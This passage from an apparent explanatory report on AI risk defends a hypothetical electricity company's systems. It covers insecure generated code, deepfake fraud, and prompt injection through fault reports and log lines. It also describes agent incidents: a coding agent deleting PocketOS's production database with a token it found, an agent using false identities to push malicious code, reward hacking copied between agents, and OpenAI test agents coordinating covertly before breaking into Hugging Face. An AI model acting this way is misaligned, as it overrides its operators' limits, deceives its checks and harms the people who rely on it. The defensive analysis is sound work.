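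An approved-package list contains only packages that someone at the company has examined. The company keeps copies of them in an internal repository and blocks its programmers' computers from the public registries. All 20 invented names then fail to install, whether or not an attacker has registered them. At a rate of 5 per cent, all 100 invented names would fail too, so the company doesn't need to know its generator's exact rate.

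The list creates work because it also blocks real packages that nobody has examined yet. If programmers request 60 new packages a month, a reviewer has to check who publishes each one, how long it has existed and what its code does. The reviewer also has to check names carefully, because 54 of the 104 shared invented names that Churilov reports are one edit away from the name of a registered package, and a reviewer in a hurry could approve the wrong one.

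An approved package can also become malicious in a later version, so the company should approve exact versions and compare each file's checksum with the one recorded at approval.

### Flaws in code that works

A package list doesn't help with flaws in code the model writes itself. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents on 450 programming tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the software should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

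Depending on the agent, between 73.6 and 91.3 per cent of results worked. But the best agent, which used Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and was secure for only 25.1 per cent of tasks. The researchers favoured difficult vulnerabilities, so this isn't the rate to expect in everyday programming. The original projects had also contained all these flaws, so the result doesn't show that AI writes less secure code than people do.

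The agents did best at preventing memory errors, where 34.3 per cent of their attempts worked and were secure. For flaws that reveal information the software should withhold, the figure was 0.7 per cent. Wu and colleagues suggest that careful programming includes memory checks anyway, whereas rules about who may see what often don't appear in the code or the instructions. A page in the billing software, for example, might work perfectly in a demonstration but let a visitor see any customer's bill by entering the account number.

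Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7 to 46.2 per cent, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by only 1.1 points. Flaws that reveal information remained common even with this sentence. The company should instead state the specific rule ("customers may see only their own bills") and have a tester check it by logging in as one customer and requesting another's bill.

#### Have newer models improved?

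The best models have become better at writing secure code, but the average has hardly changed. In the *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* from Veracode, which sells security testing, models passed 56 per cent of security tests on average, compared with 55 per cent in the company's first report. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68 per cent. Results varied greatly by type of flaw. Models avoided SQL injection 83 per cent of the time, but avoided cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, only 15 per cent of the time.

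Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested coding agents on features that human programmers had first written insecurely. With Claude 4 Sonnet, 57 per cent of the solutions worked, but only 11.8 per cent were secure. The security vendor Endor Labs extends that test to newer models in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. The 2025 models scored between 4.5 and 9.5 per cent for code that both worked and was secure, while GPT-5.5 reached 24 per cent in April 2026.

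A model's score also depends on the program it runs in. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.7 per cent in the programming tool Cursor but 14.5 per cent in Claude Code, where the older Opus 4.7 had scored 16.8 per cent. A newer model may therefore perform no better in the tool a company uses.

Results from different tests aren't comparable, because each depends on its choice of tasks. *Broken by Default* (2026), for example, found vulnerabilities in 55.8 per cent of outputs from seven models, and in 87 per cent of those for tasks involving integer arithmetic. But none of these tests supports using generated code without a security review. A second model can help with that review, since the six agents tested by Wu and colleagues made different mistakes. The best agent solved 25.1 per cent of the tasks securely, but 44 per cent were solved securely by at least one of the six.

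### A fraud by video call

In mid-January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in the United Kingdom. The message said the company had to carry out a secret transaction, the South China Morning Post reported. The employee then joined a video meeting with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and was told to make 15 transfers totalling 200 million Hong Kong dollars (about 25.6 million US dollars) to five bank accounts.

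Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first but went ahead after the call. Construction Management reported that, according to police, the criminals made the fake participants from recordings of past video conferences. Arup told Dezeen that nobody had compromised its internal systems. Better security for Arup's computers might therefore not have prevented the theft.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 AI-related complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of 893 million dollars, about 4 per cent of the 20.9 billion dollars in reported losses from all internet crime. The AI figures include uses other than fake voices and video, such as writing fraudulent messages.

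Investment fraud made up 632 million dollars of the losses linked to AI, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as colleagues or suppliers to obtain payments, made up just over 30 million. This is slightly more than Arup lost in one fraud, and about 1 per cent of the 3 billion dollars the FBI attributes to all business email compromise. The true share may be higher because victims can't report AI use they don't notice.

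### Detection, watermarks and signed provenance

A detector is usually a classifier trained on real and generated content. A watermark is a pattern that a generator adds to its output. The pattern is too faint for people to notice, but a matching program can read it.

Signed provenance is a record of a file's origin and editing history. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera or editing program calculates a checksum of the content, then signs the checksum and the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the content or the record.

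| Method | What a positive result shows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | The content resembles the generated examples used in training | It can miss output from new generators and misjudge poor phone sound |
| Watermark | A generator that adds this mark probably made the content | Many generators add no mark, editing can remove it, and a forger may copy it onto a real recording |
| Signed provenance (C2PA) | The holder of a particular key signed this content and this history | Screenshots and some websites remove the record, and a signer can make false statements |

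A valid signature doesn't prove that a picture shows a real event. Someone could use a signing camera to photograph a generated picture on a screen, and the signature would correctly show that the camera took the photograph.

A negative result from a watermark check, a signature check or a detector is weak evidence. Most genuine recordings have neither a watermark nor a signature, and a detector may give a low score only because the generator is new. None of these methods suits a live call like the one at Arup. Criminals can choose a generator that adds no watermark, and live calls seldom carry a signed record.

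A detector could still screen the calls, but fake calls are so rare that most of its alarms would be false (the base-rate problem). If the accounts department takes 5,000 calls a year and one is fake, a detector that wrongly flags 2 per cent of genuine calls will raise about 100 false alarms.

### Why a call-back works

When a caller who sounds like the finance director requests a transfer, the employee can hang up and call the director on the number in the company's directory to confirm the request. The employee then doesn't have to judge whether the first voice was real, and even a perfect copy of the director's voice doesn't help a criminal unless the criminal can also answer the director's phone.

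The Arup employee discovered the fraud only by speaking to head office after the money had gone. Calling head office before the first transfer would probably have prevented the loss. The phone number for such a check has to come from the company directory, because a criminal could supply a false one in the message or during the call.

A call-back can fail if the criminal has changed the directory or taken over the director's number. One way to take over a number is a SIM swap, in which a criminal gets the phone company to move the number to another SIM card. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025. For large payments, the employee should therefore also contact a second manager by another route.

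The more likely failure is that the employee skips the call. The message at Arup described a secret transaction, which gave the employee a reason not to ask anyone. Payment software should hold every transfer to a new account until a second employee records a call-back. Directors have to accept the delay, because if they can waive the rule by phone, an attacker who clones a director's voice can waive it too.

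### Duties of operators and recipients

The electricity company operates the voice generator for its outage line. It should get written consent from the person whose voice it copies, protect the voice sample and limit who can make recordings. Its register shows that callers hear new recordings before anyone approves them, so someone using a stolen staff account could broadcast a false safety message. Someone should listen to each recording before callers can hear it. The company should also add a watermark if the software allows it, and keep a copy of everything it publishes so it can identify forgeries later.

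Criminals could also use the line's recordings to imitate the company's voice and call customers, threatening to cut off their power unless they pay at once. The company should tell customers that it never demands payment in a recorded call, and customers who receive such a demand should call the number printed on their bill.

The company itself receives the generated code. The supplier of the generator should test whether its models write insecure code or refer to packages that don't exist, and publish the results. The company still has to review and test the code, because only its staff know who is allowed to see which bill. If the company later uses an agent that installs and runs the code it writes, it has to set up the package restrictions on the agent's computer beforehand, because no programmer will see the code before it runs.

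Criminals who run AI generators won't ask for consent or add watermarks, so the accounts department has to call back whether or not a recording has a label.

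## Agentic systems and what autonomy changes

A programmer reads the code generator's output before it goes into the billing software. The repair agent's output is an order or a crew booking, and nobody reads it first if it is below a spending limit. The agent uses much the same kind of language model as the customer assistant. It differs in the program around the model, which runs the model repeatedly and carries out the actions specified in its output.

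### One repair, step by step

Suppose a fault report says that a transformer in Mill Lane is overheating because its cooling fan has stopped.

1. The program gives the model its goal, a standing instruction to order parts and book a crew for each new fault. It adds the report and a description of each tool.
2. The model predicts text as usual, but here the text is a request to call a tool, such as a search of the parts catalogue.
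3. The program checks that the request has the right form and runs the search through the agent's account.
4. The catalogue returns two fans, and the program adds this result to the model's input.
5. The model may save a note for later jobs, for instance that the Mill Lane transformer takes the larger fan.
6. The program runs the model again with the longer input, and the model requests the next step, perhaps an order for the fan. The loop ends when the model reports that the job is done or the program reaches a limit on steps.

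The tool call in step 3 needs a credential, a password or key that proves to another system which account is calling. The document search's account can only read files. The agent's account can place orders and fill the crew calendar, so anyone who influences the model's choice of tool call can do the same.

Step 4 gives outsiders repeated chances to exert that influence. The detector stops after it reads an event and produces a score, but the agent adds each result to its input. A supplier's product page can contain an instruction that the model follows, just as an email can at the help desk, so a job can cause harm even if the fault report was harmless.

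The notes in step 5 can make an attack last. If a planted sentence leads the agent to save "buy fans only from this supplier", later orders may go there long after someone has deleted the original report. Past data also affects the detector through its monthly retraining, but the data team runs that process and can inspect the data first, whereas the agent writes its notes while it works. Each note should therefore record its source and expire after a set time, and staff should be able to read and delete it.

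Agents also act faster than people can follow. An agent limited to 500 dollars per order can still spend 180,000 dollars in an hour if it places an order every ten seconds. A recommender can produce thousands of results in that time, but they have no effect until someone reads them. According to MeriTalk, participants at a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react.

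### Errors and attacks over many steps

If each step of a job succeeds 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all n steps succeed is 0.99ⁿ, or about 90 per cent for 10 steps and 61 per cent for 50. For all 50 steps to succeed 95 per cent of the time, each step would need to succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time.

Real errors aren't independent. If the agent misreads the transformer's number early on, the parts search, the order and the booking will probably all be wrong. For the same average error rate, clustered errors affect fewer jobs, so more than 61 per cent may finish cleanly. The agent may also correct some errors, for example when a catalogue search returns no match. The calculation is still a good reason to test whole jobs instead of single steps, and to remove steps where possible. For example, an ordinary program could look up the transformer's parts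 list before the model starts.

An attacker can improve the odds of success by repeating an attack. If a planted instruction works 2 per cent of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts works is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the public can report faults by email, an attacker can easily send 50 reports containing the instruction.

#### What the hijacking tests found

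NIST uses the term "agent hijacking" for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions, such as sending out its user's data or running malicious code. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, reports that baseline attacks succeeded 11 per cent of the time and new attacks 81 per cent. Testing with only the baseline attacks would have made the agent seem fairly safe.

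Repeating the attacks raised their average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. If attempts had been independent, two would have reached 82 per cent, so here too some attacks probably failed however often the testers repeated them. The 64 per cent calculated above is therefore probably too high for an attacker who sends the same text 50 times, though it could be too low for one who rewrites the text after each failure.

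These tests used a model that is long out of date. In a 2026 follow-up, NIST said its evaluation had found DeepSeek's models still more vulnerable than leading US models. Gray Swan's more recent figures show a similar spread. Even the best result, an attack success rate of about 2 per cent within 15 attempts, is worrying for an agent that can spend money all day.

### The joint guidance on agents

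In May 2026, ASD's ACSC published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which it wrote with CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cybersecurity agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance describes generative AI as creating content for people to use or act on. An agentic system connects a generative model to other software so that it can plan and act without a person stepping in. Agents also work towards loosely specified goals, such as "keep the transformers running", which leave far more decisions to the model than an instruction like "summarise this email".

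The agencies sort the risks into five groups. The middle column below gives an example of each from the guidance, and the last column shows how something similar could happen to the repair agent.

| Risk group | Example in the guidance | At the electricity company |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool it uses and approves payments in its name. | A compromised calendar add-on places orders through the agent's account. |
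| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permission checks from start-up, so a compromised add-on can reach account functions that need a check each time. | The agent can still book a contractor's crew after the contract has ended. |
| Behaviour | An agent with the goal of maximising uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts. | An agent with the goal of closing reports quickly marks difficult faults as duplicates. |
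| Structure | Agents keep replanning and handing tasks to one another until they strain the system's resources. | The order page returns an error each time it accepts an order, and the agent retries until the company owns thirty fans. |
| Accountability | Several agents share a payment decision, and fragmented logs don't show which one caused a mistake. | The log shows an order but not the report or note that led to it. |

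The five groups overlap. Under behaviour, the guidance also describes an insider who asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, but it can delete the logs only because someone gave it write access to them, which is a privilege problem. A company will learn more by checking its agent against all five groups than by debating which group a failure belongs to.

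ASD's ACSC and its co-authors say that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They recommend starting with limited access and autonomy, then expanding both as evaluation supports it. They also suggest considering other solutions first, including dropping a low-value process. The electricity company's agent could begin by drafting orders for a buyer to send. It could later order cheap, returnable stock parts itself. Crew bookings should come last, because a wrong booking during a storm can leave a dangerous fault unattended.

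A company that followed this strict advice literally might save little work. The guidance also leaves each organisation to judge what counts as low-risk. A task can seem harmless even when the agent doing it has access to dangerous permissions, as a software company discovered in April 2026.

### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses rely on. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database. The agent was Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6.

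According to the founder's post, copied on Readwise, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system used for testing. When it found that two credentials didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It searched for an API token, a key that programs use to call a service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, and the founder says the company didn't know the token could also delete production data.

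In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events. The token had access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its screens didn't make clear which one to choose. Railway's website gave people 48 hours to cancel the deletion of a volume, but the API deleted volumes immediately. The API command also made the backups look unavailable. Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to the API too, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports. Railway now delays deleting backups as well.

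Both companies had reason to play down their own part, but they agree on the facts that matter to a defender. Nobody told the agent to delete the database, a powerful token was in a file the agent could read, and the API carried out the command immediately. No attacker was involved. If the agent had been unable to read the token, or the API had not carried out the deletion immediately, PocketOS would probably have kept its database online or restored it within minutes.

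Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through a newer Railway service with short-lived tokens, access only to chosen projects and a fixed set of tools. A fixed set of tools rules out many mistakes, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing, so Abdelwahab's claim that an agent can't go rogue there goes too far. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that an account can have permission to use a tool while the task doesn't authorise every use of it. The repair agent may book crews, for example, but a fault report about a noisy fan doesn't justify booking all of them.

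### When the agent is the source of the incident

The electricity company's incident plan probably assumes an intruder, so staff might not know how to classify a deletion like the one at PocketOS. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published on 16 October, introduces the term "control incident" for such cases. A cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information, whereas a control incident originates from the AI system. It occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the controls that keep people in charge. The limits can be implicit, so an operator doesn't need to have written "do not delete the production database".

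The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, unauthorised contact with outsiders and unauthorised movement of physical equipment. One event can belong to both categories, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The agencies also define a near-miss as a case where a control incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable but didn't happen.

Actions that result from a prompt injection or a planted backdoor count as instructed, because an adversary directed them. Suppose the repair agent needs a $9,000 part and buys it as 18 components at $500 each, which avoids the approval step. Although the purchasing records would look identical either way, this is a control incident if the model split the order to finish the job sooner, and a cybersecurity incident if a sentence hidden in the fault report told it to.

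#### How often agents overstep

Eurasia Review reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge and found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs (8 per cent). One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the investigators found no resulting harm. The testers had allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards, so this isn't the rate to expect from an ordinary product.

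Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports a much lower figure, with one laboratory disclosing six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about 1 in 23,500. This counts only incidents the laboratory noticed and disclosed, and most of the evaluations may have given the agent little opportunity to overstep. The electricity company can't use either figure as a rate for its own agent, which does different work with different permissions.

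#### Can responders tell the difference?

Lebanon24 also summarises an objection from an expert at BeyondTrust, a firm that sells identity security. The expert argues that the distinction is hard to apply because nobody usually knows the agent's intent when the incident happens. Investigators have an account, its permissions and a record of actions, so they should first ask whose credentials the agent used and later ask why it acted.

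A co-founder of the security firm Mitiga raises a related complaint in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The NIST document lists the model, the program around it, the host computer and the network as things to monitor, but omits the identities and access tokens that a deployed agent uses to act. The article recommends relying on logs from the systems that receive an agent's commands, and treating the agent's own account of events as unproven.

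Both writers work for firms that sell related products, but their objection is sound for the first hour of an incident, when the company would take the same steps in either case: stop the agent, revoke its credentials, save its inputs and notes, and check any similar agents. The cause matters afterwards. After an injection, staff have to find the planted text and look for copies in other reports and in the agent's notes. After an uninstructed action, the company has to change the task, the permissions or the model, because deleting text won't help. The incident form should therefore allow "cause unknown", so that nobody guesses under pressure.

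To settle the question later, investigators need the exact input the model received at every step. According to National Law Review's summary, the October practices call for tamper-resistant logs and for keeping tool calls that a control rejected. Rejected calls can show what an agent was attempting before it succeeded. The practices also recommend checking, before a restart, that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. The company could run the 18 recorded orders through its new purchasing rules to see which ones the rules block.

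Logs also have to be kept long enough to investigate incidents that are discovered late. According to TechRadar, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia, and nobody noticed for 72 days. If the electricity company kept its logs for only 30 days, the records of a similar incident would be gone before anyone looked for them.

### Defences around the tool call

An agent can do harm only when a program carries out one of its requests, so most of the useful defences apply at or near that point. These defences stop different things, and the PocketOS deletion can be used to compare them.

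| Defence | What it mainly stops | Main cost | Would it have prevented the PocketOS deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own identity and short-lived credentials | Use of stolen or forgotten keys | A key-issuing service that has to work even in a storm | Yes, if the stored token had already expired |
| Least privilege | Actions outside the permitted tools and amounts | Work to define each tool, and failures on unusual jobs | Yes, if the token had worked only for domains |
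| Approval for irreversible steps | Large, visible mistakes | Staff time and slower repairs | Yes, if the reviewer had read the request |
| Isolation | Use of files, keys and networks unrelated to the task | Separate machines to build and maintain | Yes, if the token file had been out of reach |
| Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions | Prompt injections that add or change steps | A less flexible agent | No, because nobody had planted any text |

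#### Credentials and permissions

A long-lived key is useful to anyone who finds it. In October 2026, the company OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that their keys for outside model providers had leaked, Lebanon24 reports. The leak affected 1.4 per cent of users, and some reported unauthorised charges of up to 1,700 dollars in a single night. Only the provider that issued a key could revoke it, and the account holder who had to request this might not know about the leak. If each key had expired after 15 minutes, a thief would have had little time to use it.

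ASD's ACSC recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic identity, that its credentials expire when the job ends, and that it authenticate again before every privileged action. These measures do not stop an injected instruction, because the agent would authenticate with its own valid credentials before carrying it out.

Least privilege limits what such an order can contain. The company can replace the agent's general purchasing tool with one that accepts only a catalogue number, a quantity of up to five and delivery to a company depot. A daily cap of 5,000 dollars would reduce the possible loss from 180,000 dollars an hour to 5,000 a day and stop the 18 split orders after the tenth. The purchasing system has to enforce these limits itself, and the agent's account must not have permission to change them.

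#### Approval and approval fatigue

People who have to approve too many requests stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Agents make it worse because one instruction from a person can lead to many actions. In BeyondTrust research cited by Lebanon24, coding agents made about 1.28 million requests to run commands over four weeks, in response to about 132,000 instructions. A user who had to approve every command would have clicked nearly ten times per instruction on average.

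If the repair agent handles 40 faults a day with ten tool calls each, and a careful check takes 30 seconds, a dispatcher would spend three hours and 20 minutes a day approving 400 calls. Most of those calls only look up information. If ten of them are expensive orders or bookings that can't be undone, checking only those takes five minutes, and the dispatcher has a reasonable chance of reading each one.

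ASD's ACSC says the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which steps need approval, and suggests classifying actions by their likelihood, impact and reversibility. The approval screen should show the price and delivery address directly from the purchasing system, because the agent's summary may repeat an attacker's wording. The company can check whether dispatchers still read the requests by inserting a few obviously wrong ones each month and counting how many the dispatchers approve.

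Sometimes it's better to make an action reversible than to ask for approval. Railway does this by delaying deletions for 48 hours. The company could hold the agent's orders for an hour before sending them to the supplier, so that anyone who spots a mistake can cancel them. A delay doesn't suit urgent repairs, so those should go to a dispatcher.

#### Isolation

The company can run each repair job on a temporary machine that stores no keys and can connect only to the catalogue, the purchasing system and the crew calendar. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend this kind of single-use infrastructure, with a strict list of permitted connections and a monitored gateway. They advise designing controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. The company should therefore check the machine for forgotten tokens before the agent can find them.

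A temporary machine erases the agent's notes after every job, so the company has to store any notes it wants to keep somewhere else. This takes extra work, but it gives the company a chance to check the notes. The company also has to choose the permitted connections carefully, since EchoLeak got data out through an approved service that fetched content from other sites.

Canaries can reveal when an agent has gone outside its limits, and the October practices recommend them, according to National Law Review. One simple kind is a fake access key. Any attempt to use it should trigger an alarm, and false alarms should be rare because no legitimate job needs the key. An agent that searched for tokens, as the one at PocketOS did, might well try the fake key first.

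#### Plans that outside text can't change

In the usual agent loop, the same model reads outside text and chooses the next action. In 2025, researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL, a design that separates these two jobs. One model sees only the trusted request and writes the whole plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the plan needs. Ordinary software then runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks every tool call against security rules before making it.

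If a dispatcher asks for the part named in a fault report, the plan could be to extract the part number, look it up in the catalogue, order one and book a crew. An instruction in the report to "order forty and send them to this address" can't add a step, because the model that reads the report can't change the plan. The instruction could still make that model return the wrong part number, so the company would add rules that the part must fit the transformer in question and that delivery addresses must come only from its own list of depots.

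Someone has to write and maintain those rules, and the design suits predictable jobs best. When a report describes an unfamiliar fault, the right next step may depend on the report's contents, which the first model can't access. The design also doesn't protect against a bad plan, such as one that would delete a volume to fix a mismatched credential. The electricity company could use the design for routine part orders, which are most of the agent's work, and limit the agent to drafting a proposal for anything unusual.

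## Systems that combine several types or several agents

The repair agent reads text from outsiders in fault reports, so its owners know to distrust its input. Such text can also pass through the company's own systems to an agent that takes input only from them, even though that agent looks safer.

Suppose the electricity company connects three systems into a security pipeline. The detector raises alarms about unusual network events, a language model summarises the log lines behind each alarm, and an agent isolates machines from the network.

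### How a log line reaches the agent

| Stage | What it reads | Who can write to that | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Network events and logs | Anyone who can send traffic to a company machine | An alarm with log lines attached |
| Language model | The attached log lines | The same outsiders, in the fields they fill in | A summary with advice |
| Isolation agent | The summary | No outsider directly, but any of them through the log lines | A command to cut off a machine |

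Staff log in from home through a public web page, which records the username from every failed attempt. An outsider can enter a sentence instead of a username, such as a claim that the security team has already cleared these attempts. The detector counts failed logins but does not check the content of the usernames, so it still raises an alarm and attaches the log lines. The language model may repeat the claim in its summary, in which case the agent leaves the machine connected. A different sentence might lead the model to wrongly implicate a control-room computer, which the agent would then disconnect.

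*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested such attacks on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, using artificial logs. Text that told the model to ignore its instructions never made it label an attack harmless, but false claims of authority made it label 68 per cent of malicious entries harmless. That figure fell to 15 per cent when the program marked each field as untrusted data, but was 33 per cent when the program also restricted the answer to a fixed list.

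Summaries were easier to corrupt. Text that imitated the end of the log produced a misleading summary 96 per cent of the time. These summaries usually left out the attack or played it down without calling it benign, so a search for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them.

Agents that read logs can carry out commands planted in them. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) gave eight models tools for repairing cloud systems and intercepted their commands before they could run. Llama 3.3 70B issued a planted command word for word in 86 per cent of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19 per cent of trials. Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, although both detected the same texts outside the logs. The tools accepted any command, so a more restricted agent could do less harm.

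These pipelines can still be worth having. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected a break-in in July 2026 using anomaly detection and a language model that sorts alarms. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the staff switched to an open-weight model on their own computers. The electricity company's summariser might also refuse to summarise the most serious alarms, so the program around it should send any refused alarm straight to a person.

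### Acting on false alarms

When analysts read the detector's alarms, the 10,000 false ones a day take up far more of their time than the 10 true ones. If the agent acts on every alarm instead, it wrongly cuts off machines or connections 10,000 times a day. If each cut lasts 15 minutes, about 104 machines or connections would be wrongly cut off at any moment.

Suppose the company adds a second check that passes 90 per cent of true alarms and 1 per cent of false ones, and whose mistakes are independent of the detector's. About 9 true and 100 false alarms remain, so the agent still makes about 11 needless disconnections for each justified one. A third independent check of the same quality would leave about 8 true alarms and 1 false one. But an alarm now has to pass every check, so an intruder who fools any one of them stays connected.

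#### When two checks share a weakness

The nightly backup copies large files at odd hours, which sets off some of the false alarms. If the second check also mistakes large copies for theft, it passes all the backup alarms and 1 per cent of the others. If s is the share of false alarms that come from the backup, the number that get through is

10,000 × (s + 0.01 × (1 − s))

| Share of false alarms caused by the backup | False alarms after the second check | Share of remaining alarms that are real |
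|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 8.3% |
| 1% | 199 | 4.3% |
| 5% | 595 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 2,080 | 0.4% |

Attackers can also exploit a weakness that two checks share. If the second check is another language model that reads the same log lines, one sentence planted in those lines may fool both models.

Buying the second model from a different supplier may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often agree when both are wrong, especially when the models are more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared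 with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Although none of these studies tested security alarms, they are still a good reason to base the second check on different evidence instead of a different model. For the backup, an ordinary program could look up whether that machine was scheduled to copy files at that hour.

#### How much the agent may do alone

The best argument for automatic isolation is that it is fast. The intruders at Hugging Face spread through several groups of servers over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes.

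The electricity company could let the agent isolate office computers by itself but require an operator's approval to isolate machines on the control network. With an independent second check, a responder would have to review about 109 cases a day, or one every 13 minutes. A cap of 20 isolations an hour would limit the damage from a faulty detector, but an intruder could use up the cap by setting off false alarms first. Once the agent reaches the cap, further alarms should therefore go to a person immediately.

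### When agents give each other work

Suppose the isolation agent can also ask the repair agent to send a crew to any substation computer it has cut off. Its own account can't book crews, but it can get the repair agent to book them, and so can anyone who influences it through a log line. To work out what an agent can do, the company has to include the permissions of every agent that accepts its requests, and of every agent those agents can ask in turn. The repair agent should accept only one narrow type of request from the isolation agent, such as one crew for each isolated substation computer.

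Models tend to comply with requests from other agents. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested ran a malicious command when a peer agent requested it, without any hidden instruction. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) cites a lower figure from that study, 82.4 per cent, which is still twice the rate it gives for direct prompt injection.

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) treats trust as a setting with three parts: how readily one agent accepts another's claims, what it may do as a result, and how quickly someone can withdraw that permission. Across 1,488 chains of interactions, risk increased as agents trusted each other more. A company can choose these settings separately for each pair of agents.

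Agents can also trigger each other in a loop. The isolation agent cuts off a substation computer. The repair agent sees that the computer has stopped reporting, books a crew and reconnects it to run a test. The detector flags the test as unusual, so the isolation agent cuts the computer off again. If each round takes ten minutes, the repair agent books 144 crews a day. The team running each of the three systems could show that its own system had worked as designed, so the company needs one person who is responsible for the whole pipeline and can stop it.

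### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that read each other's work can copy bad behaviour without anyone asking them to. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked, and fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. Its instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the expected answer.

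Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats didn't fully stop the copying. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated.

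Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12 per cent when they posted warnings. On a second problem, no agent copied the cheat.

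These rates don't apply to agents in general. About four-fifths of the agents used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

Cheating can also start without a planted example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. One found a way to trick the automatic checker, and others learned it from a shared library that stored every accepted proof.

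Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents warn the others before it is accepted. In one experiment, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82 per cent cheated if the system had already accepted it. The company could also keep rejected work out of its agents' shared notes, though Vaid didn't test whether that stops cheating from spreading.

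### The break-in at Hugging Face

The intruders at Hugging Face were agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to exploit software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, mainly covers 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to be isolated from each other, but they all had access to one internal service. About 1,200 used it as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face.

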